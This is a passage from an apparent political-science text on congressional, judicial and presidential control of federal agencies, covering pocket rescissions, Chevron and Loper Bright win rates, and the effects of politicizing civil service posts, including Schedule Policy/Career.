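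The legal scholar Neal Devins argued in 1987 that spending bills are a poor place to make policy because Congress cannot fully consider or explain it there, though he accepted that riders are sometimes necessary. Another limitation is that Congress can more easily use money to stop an agency than to make it act, since acting requires someone in the executive branch to spend it.

### The Impoundment Control Act

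The president can disable Congress's lever by impounding funds, that is, by delaying or refusing to spend money Congress has appropriated. A larger budget is no reward if the agency never receives it. After President Nixon withheld money on a large scale, Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which permits two kinds of withholding, as GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* explains:

- A **deferral** is a temporary delay. The president may use one to prepare for contingencies, to save money through efficiency or changed requirements, or where a law specifically allows it. It cannot last beyond the end of the fiscal year on September 30.
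- A **rescission** is a permanent cancellation. The president may propose one for any reason, including disagreement with the policy. The executive branch may withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the proposal, but must then release it unless Congress has passed a bill cancelling it.

Either chamber can therefore keep the funds available by doing nothing. The procedure works as intended when Congress agrees with the president. In July 2025, Congress cancelled about $9 billion at President Trump's request, the first successful use of the procedure since 1992.

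GAO polices the Act on behalf of Congress. It must review every proposal and report any withholding that the president has not disclosed. Its head, the comptroller general, may sue to have the money released, but only after a 25-day wait.

### The clock runs out in 2025

Most appropriations expire if agencies do not commit them to a recipient by a fixed date. In a "pocket rescission", the president proposes a cancellation so late that the money expires before the end of the 45 days Congress has to consider it. If Congress does nothing, the money is lost, whereas normally the president would have to release it.

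On August 28, 2025, President Trump proposed cancelling $4.9 billion in foreign aid that would expire on September 30. The request reached the Senate eleven days after it reached the House, and GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2025) calculated that the 45-day period for Congress to consider it would run until October 23.

The dispute is about one sentence of the Act, which says that money proposed for rescission "shall be made available" unless Congress completes a rescission bill within the 45 days. *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) sets out the two readings. GAO argues that nobody can make money available after it expires, so the executive branch must release it while agencies still have time to use it. GAO also thinks the administration's reading would let a president in effect repeal part of a law, as the Line Item Veto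 Act of 1996 did before the Supreme Court struck it down.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replies that the Act gives the president 45 days and sets no deadline for sending a proposal. Congress expressly barred deferrals from running past the fiscal year but set no such limit for rescissions, and OMB infers that the omission was deliberate. On this view, the money lapses because of the expiry date Congress set, so the president repeals nothing. Legislative Procedure's *Pocket Rescissions Are Not Illegal* also defends the tactic, describing the withholding as temporary while Congress considers the request.

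GAO has the stronger argument, though the Supreme Court has not decided the issue. OMB's best argument is its comparison with deferrals, and GAO acknowledges in *What is a “Pocket Rescission” and is It Legal?* (2025) that its own position has evolved since the 1970s. But deferrals have no 45-day limit, so Congress had to give them some other end date. For rescission proposals, it had already specified when withheld money must be released. Under OMB's reading, that requirement would also have no effect whenever a president waits until late summer to propose a rescission.

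### Who may sue?

The 2025 case was mainly about who could sue. Organisations that received foreign aid grants had sued in February, before the president sent any proposal. On August 13 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 against them. Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* quotes Judge Karen Henderson as reasoning that Congress would not have created a complex procedure for resolving disputes with the president and then, without saying so, let any citizen sue. Judge Florence Pan, dissenting, thought the majority was enabling the executive to disobey statutes for policy reasons.

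The court's amended opinion of August 28 still barred private groups from enforcing the Impoundment Control Act, but left open whether they could sue to enforce the appropriations laws. The president sent his $4.9 billion proposal within hours.

The grantees used the legal route the court had left open, and on September 3 a district judge, Amir Ali, ordered the administration to spend the money. He appeared to conclude that a proposal gives the president no power to withhold funds at all. That position goes further than GAO's and conflicts with the practice of presidents from both parties. The appeals court refused to suspend his order, but the Supreme Court suspended it on September 26, allowing the administration to withhold about $4 billion.

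Public Citizen's *The Supreme Court's Decision in AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition*, a summary from the grantees' side, reports two grounds for the Court's order. The administration had made a sufficient showing that the Act prevented the grantees from suing, and the harm to the administration's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to the grantees. The Court said this was not a final ruling, but the money expired four days after the order. Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, replied that the Act's text preserves such suits and that private plaintiffs had helped Congress defeat Nixon's impoundments.

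### What spending records can prove

GAO investigated many other withholdings in 2025. In the ten recent decisions it lists, it found violations in four cases, both violations and lawful conduct in two, and no violation in four. The violations included withholding research grants from the National Institutes of Health and money for Head Start, a programme for young children.

The library agency, one of the four clear violators, never answered GAO's questions. GAO managed without its cooperation because federal spending leaves public records, which prevent a silent agency from having an information monopoly. The agency committed $90 million to eight grant programmes in the first five months of 2025, down from $191 million in the same months of 2024. Its acting director also stated under oath that it had terminated about 1,200 competitive grants and kept about 100.

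Low spending alone does not prove that an agency withheld money unlawfully, because it may reflect a lawful delay. GAO also reviewed a pause in a water recycling programme at the Department of the Interior and found no violation. In the library case, the executive order to shrink the agency and the director's testimony provided evidence of motive that the payments alone could not.

The case also shows how budget data can mislead statistical studies. Congress appropriated the same amount for the library agency in 2024 and 2025, but payments collapsed as the agency obeyed the president at the expense of Congress, its other principal. A researcher who used appropriations to measure the agency's resources would miss the change, and one who used payments might mistake it for disobedience by the staff.

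### New limits and a second cancellation

In early 2026 Congress put dozens of provisions into its spending laws to restrict how the administration handled money. OMB promptly denied that the provisions had compromised any of its authority to control spending, according to a *New York Times* report cited in a press log by the budget newsletter fedbudgetguy. In January the Senate rejected a permanent ban on pocket rescissions.

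On September 25, 2026, with five days left in the fiscal year and the House away until after the November election, the president proposed cancelling another $810 million. *Trump's $810 Million in Funding Cuts Are Unconstitutional* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that most of it, $567 million, was for refugee resettlement. Four days after the proposal, GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) repeated that the president could not withhold the money past its expiry.

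| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of proposal | August 28 | September 25 |
| Days until the money expired | 33 | 5 |
| Amount | $4.9 billion | $810 million |
| Accounts affected | 15 | 11 |
| Main subject | Foreign aid | Domestic programmes |
| First response of the courts | An order to spend, which the Supreme Court suspended | A temporary extension for $56 million |

Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump's funding clawback* (2026) reported that housing groups, education grantees and several states sued within days. Late on September 30, Judge Jia Cobb suspended the expiry of $56 million in housing counselling grants so that she could hear both sides, according to Hood-Nuño's *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds* (2026). The government objected that a court cannot override deadlines set by Congress. This is a serious legal point, though an awkward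 one for an administration accused of using those deadlines to defeat Congress's spending decisions.

These plaintiffs have some advantages over the foreign aid groups. The administration cannot defend cuts to housing advice by citing foreign affairs. The housing groups also argue that the administration was punishing them for their views, a free speech claim that does not depend on the Impoundment Control Act. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the cuts, argues in *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds* that a president who waits until the House has left can hardly claim to be in dialogue with Congress.

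### A penalty that nobody triggers

Fire-alarm oversight needs somebody to notice a violation and somebody to respond. The people who lost grants noticed at once and complained loudly, but in 2025 the Supreme Court doubted that they had the right to sue. GAO has that right but had not used it by early October 2026. Senator Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, said this was because GAO had only an acting head, who was wary of suing without direct approval from Congress. House Republicans had earlier advanced a bill that would have barred GAO from bringing such suits.

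Congress could have given that approval, but John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said he expected the courts to have the final word, Freking (2026) reported in *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*. This resembles Gailmard's model, in which each overseer leaves the work to another. Thune also said that many senators agreed with some of the cuts, so Congress's inaction may partly reflect consent. It is impossible to tell, because the proposal came too late for legislators who objected to vote on it.

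Even a reliable plaintiff might not deter a president, because courts usually order only that the money be released. Suppose withholding a grant is worth 10 to the president, and losing in court means giving up that 10 and bearing 1 in legal and political costs. Withholding is worthwhile unless the chance of a timely loss in court exceeds about 91%. In the earlier example, where a committee could impose a penalty of 40 on an agency, a 25% chance of the penalty was enough to deter the agency.

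Because of the 25-day wait, GAO could not have sued over the new proposal in 2026 before the money expired, however determined its leader. The Congressional Research Service's options for Congress include shortening the wait and stating clearly that grantees may sue, but either change would still depend on a plaintiff winning before the deadline. Congress could also treat money as already committed once a president proposes to cancel it, so that it cannot expire while Congress considers the proposal. The president would probably veto this change as a separate bill, so Congress's best chance of passing it may be to attach it to a spending law he needs.

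## Court records: judges as monitors of agencies

Only a small share of lawsuits against agencies concern withheld money. Most challenge rules and orders, and they work as fire alarms that alert a judge instead of a congressional committee. The plaintiff pays to find a rule's faults, and the judge can strike the rule down. Congress only has to decide who may sue, in which court and on what grounds.

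Plaintiffs often have a lot to gain from challenging a rule. *Deference Realities* (Stiglitz 2026) reports that a major rule can cost an industry more than $100 million a year, while the payments EPA had to make toward its opponents' legal fees were around $100,000 each. Even if a lawsuit cost ten times that, or $1 million, about a 1% chance of winning would justify it.

### What a legislature needs from its courts

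This kind of monitoring works only if somebody has the right to sue. Judges normally require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. A manufacturer with a large compliance bill can meet it more easily than a person who breathes slightly dirtier air. Courts are also better at stopping agencies than at making them act. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson 2007) notes that suits to force an agency to regulate rarely succeed, and that the agency keeps most of its discretion even when they do.

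The judge also needs a record to review. Notice and comment produces one, but advice given over the telephone does not.

Finally, the judges' own views must not be too far from those of the coalition that passed the law. New Dealers accepted court review in 1946 only after Roosevelt had filled the courts with his appointees. Charles Shipan's *Designing Judicial Review* (1997) examined how legislators and interest groups fought over the review clauses in communications law because they expected those clauses to affect policy. McNollgast (1995) added that lower-court judges are themselves agents of the Supreme Court, which can review only a small share of their decisions, so they have some room to drift from its preferences.

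Matthew Stephenson compared leaving unclear legal questions to courts with leaving them to agencies. An agency tends to lean the same way on every issue, but its direction changes with the president. Courts vary more from issue to issue, because different judges hear different cases, but their rulings last. If a law has ten unclear clauses, an agency may read all ten in industry's favour for four years and against it for the next four. Courts may split them six to four and keep those readings. A legislature worried mainly about the next election has reason to prefer the courts.

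### Work that a court can and cannot see

A judge can check whether an agency followed the required procedure, compiled a detailed record and answered the main objections, but it is much harder to tell whether the agency's scientists read the studies carefully. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson modelled an agency whose overseer sees only some of its work and can only accept or reject the result. The model also fits the president's regulatory reviewers, who can check a cost-benefit calculation more easily than harms that are hard to price.

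The agency first decides whether to issue a rule, and then how much visible and hidden effort to put into it. Both kinds of effort improve the rule, with diminishing returns, and each extra unit burdens the agency more than the last. The court observes the visible effort and infers the hidden effort from it. It upholds the rule if it expects the result to be at least as good as existing policy.

Suppose *x* units of either type of effort add 6*x* − *x*²/10 to the quality of the rule, and a total effort of *t* lowers the agency's payoff by *t*²/10. For any visible effort *v*, the agency does best with hidden effort of 15 − *v*/2. It cuts back on hidden work as visible work increases, because its staff are already busy.

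| Visible effort | Hidden effort | Quality of the rule | Cost to the agency | Quality minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 14 | 8 | 106 | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| 18 | 6 | 108 | 57.6 | 50.4 |
| 22 | 4 | 106 | 67.6 | 38.4 |
| 26 | 2 | 100 | 78.4 | 21.6 |
| 30 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

Without a court, the agency chooses 10 units of each kind of effort. If the court values existing policy at 106, the agency has to raise its visible effort to 14 units. The rule's quality rises from 100 to 106, but the mix is wasteful, since 11 units of each would be equally burdensome for the agency and produce a quality of 107.8.

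Past 18 units, more visible effort makes the rule worse. A judge who insisted on 26 would get a rule no better than an unreviewed one, and it would be almost twice as burdensome to produce. The agency never goes past 18 in the model, because the court cares about quality rather than paperwork and the agency does no more visible work than it must. Any rule it issues under pressure from the court is therefore better than the one it would have issued otherwise. Real judges who applied a fixed checklist might still demand too much visible effort.

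The danger of review in the model is that the agency may give up. Suppose the agency values existing policy at 59. Without review it would issue the rule and get 60, but with review it would get only 57.6, so it does nothing. Yet both sides would prefer a rule with 10.8 units of each type of effort to existing policy, since its quality would be about 106.3 and the agency would get 59.6. The agency cannot issue that rule because the court cannot know that the agency would do the hidden work. If the court valued existing policy at 110, no amount of visible effort would persuade it to accept a rule.

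An agency in this position has no reason to hide its work, unlike Weber's secretive officials. The court cannot credibly demand a rule better than existing policy, so being able to show all its effort would only save the agency money.

Whether the public gains from judicial review depends on whether the problem is slack or drift. If extra effort only reduces officials' leisure, and the public shares the agency's view of existing policy, the best court is more sceptical of regulation than the public is, provided it does not stop the agency from regulating. If the public shares the court's view and the effort uses resources the public needs elsewhere, making the agency work harder is a mistake, because the resulting rule is only just as good as existing policy and those resources are gone. In that case, review helps only when it stops the rule altogether.

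In this model, the agency issues only rules that will survive review, so the court never strikes any down. The court's record would therefore match that of a court that approved everything.

### Chevron and agencies' win rates

Real agencies do lose in court, often because a judge thinks they have misread the statute. In 1981 EPA let states treat a whole factory as a single source of air pollution. The Supreme Court upheld this reading in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) and set out a two-step test, which Craig (2025) describes in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. At step one, a court asked whether Congress had directly settled the question, and enforced the answer if it had. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court at step two accepted any permissible reading by the agency, even one it would not have chosen itself.

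*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker 2017) examined 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013 in opinions citing *Chevron*. Agencies won 71% of the time. They won 77.4% of the time when the court applied the *Chevron* test and 53.6% when it did not. William Eskridge and Lauren Baer had found much smaller differences at the Supreme Court between 1984 and 2006.

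| Standard the court applied | Agency wins, appeals courts | Agency wins, Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|
| *Chevron* | 77.4% | 76.2% |
| *Skidmore*, which gives a reading weight if it is persuasive | 56.0% | 73.5% |
| No deference | 38.5% | 66.0% |

Barnett and Walker suggest that *Chevron* may have mattered mostly as a way for the Supreme Court to supervise lower courts. That fits McNollgast's picture of judges as agents.

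The gap in the appeals courts is not necessarily the effect of deference, however, because judges had some choice over which test to use. If every judge decided the outcome first and then cited *Chevron* only when upholding the agency, the gap would be very large even though the doctrine had no effect. Judges had similar choice between *Chevron*'s two steps, since they could stop at step one by finding the statute clear. Agencies won 93.8% of the interpretations that reached step two but only 39.0% of those that courts resolved at step one. Barnett and Walker also left out cases that never mentioned *Chevron*.

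### Why win rates mislead

Stiglitz used language models, rather than citations, to sort about 500,000 published decisions going back to 1875. Around 28,000 involved an agency's reading of a statute. In the appeals courts, agencies won about 60% of the time in each of three periods (before 1937, from 1937 to *Chevron*, and after *Chevron*), even though deference had increased from each period to the next. Stiglitz also found little effect when comparing the same judges' decisions before and after each change.

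But the win rate can stay constant despite a real change, because agencies consider how courts will respond when they choose their rules. In a model that Stiglitz uses, an agency chooses how boldly to read a statute, on a scale from 0 to 1, and judges differ in how much boldness they will tolerate. The agency's payoff equals the boldness of its reading if the court upholds it, and zero otherwise.

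If judges' tolerance is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a reading of boldness *x* survives with probability 1 − *x*. The agency does best at 0.5 and wins half its cases. If deference adds 0.2 to every judge's tolerance, an agency that stayed at 0.5 would win 70% of the time, but it does better by moving to 0.6 and winning 60%. Half the effect of deference then goes into bolder rules, which a count of wins does not measure. In a survey of 128 federal rule drafters, Walker found some direct support for the idea that agencies interpret statutes more aggressively when they are confident of *Chevron* deference.

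The model also suggests that when deference ends, readings of 0.6 that agencies had already adopted would win only 40% of the time. The win rate would then recover to 50% as agencies became more cautious. Early figures would therefore exaggerate the lasting fall in the win rate. After the recovery, agencies would still be adopting more cautious readings than they did under deference, but the win rate would not show this change.

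Another problem is that court records omit cases nobody brings. Stiglitz assumes that plaintiffs challenge most important rules, citing a review by EPA's lawyers under Ruckelshaus that put the share at 80%. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2024) studied all 1,870 major rules issued from 1996 to 2023 and found that most were never challenged. Stiglitz's result is very sensitive to missing cases. In one of his own calculations for the change of 1937, if 25% of potential cases were missing beforehand and 40% afterwards, the true effect could be anything from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 11.

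Stiglitz offers workload as an alternative explanation. Judges are generalists with a few clerks, so they tend to side with an agency unless they care enough about a case to spend time opposing it. He proposes testing this with events such as Congress's 1978 decision to increase the number of appeals judgeships by about a third. If he is right, adding judges would affect how agencies fare in court more than rewriting the doctrine would.

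### After Loper Bright

On June 28, 2024, the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to overrule *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a dispute over whether fishing companies had to pay for government observers on their boats. The majority relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". Judges must now find a statute's single best meaning for themselves. They may still give weight to an agency's view, and earlier rulings based on *Chevron* remain in force. If the best reading is that Congress gave the agency discretion, the court checks only that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion.

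Craig found that in the first six months, lower federal courts invalidated new rules almost 84% of the time but upheld other agency actions in more than 60% of cases. That is roughly what the model predicts for rules that agencies wrote expecting courts to defer, although Craig thinks many of these rules would have been vulnerable anyway.

Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, analysed 91 cases from the first 14 months:

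| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier *Chevron* ruling still applied | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

When a court finds that an agency has discretion, the agency wins almost as often as agencies did at *Chevron*'s second step. But courts found discretion in only a fifth of these cases, while roughly half of the interpretations in Barnett and Walker's study reached step two.

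The 57% figure is well below Barnett and Walker's 71% but close to the 58% that Stiglitz found for the appeals courts over the long run, so whether it is a fall depends on the comparison. Thomson Reuters's *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* quotes a Justice Department lawyer who called agencies' win rates "pretty consistent" so far. With only 91 cases, the margin of error is about 10 points even if the sample is representative.

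The mix of rules is changing too. In an April 2025 memorandum, President Trump told agencies to review regulations that might conflict with *Loper Bright* and consider repealing them, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Future is Loper Bright*. If agencies withdraw the rules most likely to lose in court, their win rate could rise even though *Loper Bright* gave courts more power over agencies. The memorandum also lets a president use the courts' new standard to justify removing a predecessor's policies.

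### More control for Congress, or for judges?

Supporters of *Loper Bright* see it as a way to hold agencies to what Congress enacted. On this view, a lower win rate for agencies shows courts correcting drift, as the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) argues. Congress can still write clauses that expressly give an agency wide discretion, and the 16 wins in 18 cases suggest that judges respect them. The Clean Air Act's reference to the Administrator's "judgment" about soot appears to be such a clause.

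There is weaker evidence for the Court majority's view that *Chevron* also let agencies change their readings at will, which would have allowed each new president to redirect old laws. *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* (Bressman and Stack, 2025) studied two decades of regulations that the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld under *Chevron* and found that agencies seldom reversed their interpretations.

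Critics reply that an ambiguous statute often contains no instruction from Congress for a judge to find, so the judge ends up making the policy. Gridlock can then protect the judge's policy from Congress, as it protects an agency's. Judges' preferences also matter. Bloomberg Law's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB’s Court Tests* (2026) reports that, since March 2021, the National Labor Relations Board had won 70% of its appeals before panels with a majority of Republican appointees and 81% before those with a Democratic majority. The period began well before *Loper Bright*, so the decision did not create the gap. But if judges were only finding what Congress meant, it should make little difference which panel heard a case. Comparable cases after 2024 would support the critics if the gap widened and the decision's supporters if it narrowed.

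Congress could settle part of the argument by stating which questions it wants agencies to decide. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Could Just Say What It Delegates* (2026) reports that it had not begun to do so by August 2026. Until it does, judges will decide which words give agencies discretion. Goodwin and Holm cite "crime of child abuse" as a phrase that courts chose to define themselves when they could have left it to an agency.

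## Personnel records and surveys: loyalty against competence

Presidents can also influence an agency by choosing who works there. Politicization means filling more posts with people chosen for loyalty or removable at will. Under the ally principle, loyal appointees should reduce policy drift. But they may know less about the work and leave sooner. Career staff who see outsiders take the best jobs also have less reason to build expertise.

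In 2001 President George W. Bush put his former campaign manager, Joseph Allbaugh, in charge of the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Gallo and Lewis (2012), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, report that many experienced career staff left within two years. Congress and the press later criticised Allbaugh's successor, Michael Brown, for the agency's response to Hurricane Katrina. But this one case cannot show whether appointees generally do worse.

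### Programme scores under appointees and career managers

The Bush administration made a broader comparison possible by scoring almost every federal programme from 0 to 100. Examiners at the president's budget office, OMB, worked through 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions with each agency. Results counted for half of the score, and the rest depended on the programme's purpose and design, planning and management. Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, matched the first 614 programmes to the people who headed the bureaus running them:

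| Type of manager | Had worked in the bureau before | Average months in the job | Had managed outside government | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career executive | 71% | 38 | 4% | 69.6 |
| Appointee confirmed by the Senate | 25% | 20 | 46% | 63.5 |
| Other political appointee | 37% | 17 | 52% | 58.7 |

Appointees also tended to run more expensive programmes, which may be harder to manage. After accounting for budgets, programme types and political origins, Lewis still found that programmes run by appointees scored 5 to 6 points lower. That is roughly the difference between the 10th percentile and the 5th.

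Experience seems to explain most of the gap. Managers who had worked in the bureau before scored about 5 points higher, and another 10 months in the job added 2 to 2.5 points, with no further benefit after seven to ten years. Appointees' business experience and higher degrees made no detectable difference. Managers who had worked in Congress or the White House scored 13 to 15 points higher on purpose and design, but not on planning, management or results. Loyal appointees may therefore be good at turning a president's wishes into a clear plan and less good at carrying it out. Lewis came to similar conclusions about experience and tenure in *The Politics of Presidential Appointments* (2008).

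The main difficulty is that presidents do not assign managers at random. If they send appointees to the hardest programmes, those programmes will score badly whoever runs them. OMB scored each programme only once, so nobody can compare the same programme under an appointee and a career manager. Lewis found no sign that non-random assignment had distorted the results, using a statistical method meant to allow for it. But the method requires a factor that affects who gets the job but not how the programme performs, and such factors are hard to find.

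The gap grew when Lewis left out programmes created under full Democratic control. It should have shrunk if part of the gap came from appointees who wanted their programmes to fail, for example because a Republican president had sent them to run down a programme that Democrats created.

The scores may be political, since they came from the president's own budget office. Gallo and Lewis found that programmes in conservative agencies, such as the Treasury and the Defense Department, scored 4 to 8 points higher than those in liberal ones, such as the Departments of Labor and Education. Either the examiners were biased or the conservative agencies were better run. Scores from a Democratic administration might have shown which, but President Obama dropped the system. Lewis argues that any bias towards particular managers would probably have favoured the president's appointees, so the true gap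 between appointees and career managers could be larger.

In a survey of career executives who had taken part in the scoring, only 44% said that the scores at least sometimes reflected real differences between programmes, while 37% said they rarely or never did. Gallo and Lewis therefore repeated their analysis using only agencies where more than half of these executives thought the scores had some validity. Programmes under appointees still scored almost 7 points lower than those under career managers.

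Gallo and Lewis also used a larger set of 1,016 programmes to compare appointees who had worked for Bush's campaign or the national party with other appointees. Programmes run by the former campaign and party workers scored 9 to 13 points lower, a large difference, but there were only 16 such managers. The difference shrinks to between 4 and 6 points, and becomes statistically uncertain, when the analysis accounts for each programme's department. Departments that receive campaign staff thus tend to have weak programmes in general. Repeated appointments of this kind may have damaged those departments, or presidents may put campaign staff where they expect expertise to matter least.

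The accuracy of revenue forecasts measures performance without relying on an examiner's opinion. Lewis cites his research with George Krause and James Douglas on American states, which found that the most accurate forecasts came from agencies that combined an appointed director with career staff, or a career director with staff the governor could dismiss. Forecasting is unusual government work, but the finding suggests that some politicization can be better than none or a great deal.

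### Contracts and officials who disagree with the president

*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) studies what happens when a career official works for a president he or she opposes, something programme scores cannot show. It matches federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to identify the party affiliation of almost two million employees.

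Political appointees were 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. The share of Democrats among career staff barely changed, so whichever party held the presidency, many officials belonged to the other one.

Spenkuch and colleagues then studied more than 15,000 procurement officers, who award and supervise government contracts. They compared each officer's contracts under presidents of the officer's own party with those under presidents of the other party. This deals with assignment better than the programme scores do, because an officer's lack of ability would affect contracts under both presidents. The data covered about 1.08 million contracts, which cost on average 18.6% more than the initial price.

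Overruns were lower by about 1% of the contract's initial value when the officer and the president belonged to the same party. That is about 6% of the average overrun, slightly less than the 8% in Spenkuch and colleagues' 2021 working paper. The effect was concentrated in contracts worth at least $25,000, where it was 1.8% of initial value, or $1,800 on a $100,000 contract. Delays on longer contracts were also shorter when the officer and the president shared a party. The results were similar for Democratic and Republican officers, so they probably don't reflect something peculiar to one party or president.

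These costs look more like slack than drift, because an officer who lets a building repair run late does not bring policy closer to his or her own views. The officers' workloads, the difficulty of their contracts and the link between performance and promotion did not change with the president, so Spenkuch and colleagues suspected low morale. They tested this with 5.6 million responses to an annual survey of federal employees. Staff who were likely to be Democrats reported more effort and a stronger sense of purpose under Democratic presidents.

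The survey evidence is weaker than the evidence on contracts because the survey is anonymous and does not ask about party, so the researchers had to estimate each person's chance of being a Democrat from sex, minority status and department. When staff were likely to share the president's party, they also reported more frequent and constructive feedback from supervisors, though this effect was considerably smaller than the effect on morale. Some of the extra cost may therefore come from poor working relationships rather than from officials who have stopped trying.

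Replacing every officer who disagrees with the president would not necessarily save money. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2019) found that more competent federal offices had smaller cost overruns, shorter delays and fewer renegotiations. To separate competence from other differences between offices, the researchers used the deaths of certain employees, which change an office's competence for reasons unrelated to its contracts. A president who replaces an experienced opponent with a loyal newcomer may gain effort but lose skill, and both affect contract costs.

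The modest size of the effect fits older research. In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), John Brehm and Scott Gates used surveys of federal employees and studies of social workers and police officers. They found that officials seldom shirked and very rarely sabotaged policy, and that their own attitudes and those of their colleagues mattered more than supervision. These findings may understate shirking, because people may underreport their own and police officers may work harder while a researcher is in the car. A more important limitation is that officials can work hard at something the president opposes, as EPA staff appear to have done when they stepped up enforcement after President Reagan took office.

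### Who leaves, and who keeps learning

Disagreement with a president can also lead officials to resign. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (2016 working paper, revised and published in 2021), Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis found that most of the civil service was very stable after elections, but senior career staff were more likely to leave, especially in agencies whose views differed from the president's. Political factors raised their turnover by as much as 30.9% in some agencies during a president's first three years.

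That percentage represents a small absolute change, because few senior executives leave in a normal year. NBER's *Bureaucratic 'Churn' after Presidential Elections*, a summary of the working paper, puts the average increase for senior executives at 20%, or 1.6 percentage points. The data cover 3.5 million employees from 1988 to 2011, a period with four changes of president. Vanderbilt University (2017) gave different figures from the same research, with annual turnover among senior executives rising from 8% to 8.6% overall and to 10.2% in agencies at odds with the president.

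An official may resign in protest, because a superior made the job unbearable, or because a change of president was a convenient time to retire. Spenkuch and colleagues describe a manual from the Nixon White House that advised appointees to tell unwanted career executives privately that they should go, with "no witnesses in the room". Personnel records would show such a departure as voluntary. Whatever the reason for a resignation, the president gets a vacancy to fill without dismissing anyone, and the agency loses experience.

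Appointees also leave, usually sooner. Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits* counted 934 departures in the first 18 months of President Trump's second term among two groups of appointees who do not need Senate confirmation. The figure was 426 under Obama and 432 under Biden. Trump appointed more of them, which explains part of the difference, so the count does not show that each appointee was twice as likely to leave.

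Politicization may do more lasting damage if those who stay stop investing in expertise, as Gailmard and Patty's model of slackers and zealots predicts. Mark Richardson tested this in *Politicization and Expertise* (2019) with a survey of federal executives. He linked politicization to career executives' plans to leave and to less investment in policy expertise. The survey can capture decisions that personnel files leave out, such as whether to master a new subject. But unhappy executives may be more likely to call their agency politicized, which would exaggerate the relationship.

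### Schedule Policy/Career

On June 3, 2026, President Trump signed an order that moved about 8,000 senior career employees into a new category called Schedule Policy/Career. They lost most of their protection from dismissal, including the right to appeal. In principle they remain career staff, whom agencies must hire on merit rather than for their politics. Schedule G, which Trump created in July 2025, is instead for political appointees. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), these appointees will generally leave with the president who appointed them.

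The administration defends the policy on grounds of both democracy and poor performance. The White House order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, argues that an elected president must be able to remove people who influence policy. It also states that barely two fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could remove one for serious underperformance. Scott Kupor, head of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, said that employees could hold any political views if they carried out lawful orders. Bogardus (2026), in *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*, reports that Kupor also ruled out loyalty tests and mass layoffs.

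The supervisors' answers are evidence of a real problem, but they do not show how many poor performers there are or whether they hold the posts the order covers. The argument about responsiveness has more support. Spenkuch and colleagues found a measurable cost when officials and presidents disagree, and until recently presidents could do little about it.

Critics fear a return to the 19th-century spoils system, in which presidents gave government jobs to their supporters. In *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, the legal scholar Bednar (2026) reviewed the order's 229-page list of posts and found that many involve internal management, such as procurement and personnel, rather than policy. The list also includes epidemiologists and physicians at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Coverage varies widely by agency. OMB listed 137 positions for 518 employees, while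 the Department of Agriculture listed 81 for more than 74,000.

Another objection is that, under OPM's rules, whistleblower complaints from these employees go to their own agency's general counsel instead of an independent office, according to Defense One (2026). Kupor said the order would not interfere with whistleblower protections. Even so, an official may reasonably hesitate to report the head of an agency to that agency's lawyer. This could deprive Congress of one of the fire alarms it relies on.

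OPM originally estimated that the category could cover 50,000 positions. Bednar suspects that the administration started with mostly senior posts because they are easier to defend in court, and expects it to add more. An official told Bogardus in June that no additions were planned, but Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* that by August the department was looking for more posts to convert.

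Two unions and two whistleblower and public employee groups have sued. They dispute whether the posts influence policy, as the law requires. They also argue that the government violated the Constitution when it removed, without a hearing, job protections that employees had already earned. Bednar adds that OPM ignored or misrepresented many of the comments on its rule. About 94% of the more than 40,000 comments opposed the rule, although commenters are not a representative sample.

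As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether the new category is lawful, but related cases are further along. The administration has dismissed some employees under the president's Article II powers, bypassing civil service law altogether. In October, Judge Jesse Furman held that such firings violate both civil service law and the separation of powers (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). On December 4, Wagner reported that another case could proceed (2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). If higher courts accept the Article II argument, a president could dismiss career staff without Schedule Policy/Career, and the lawsuits against it would matter much less.

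### How to test the order

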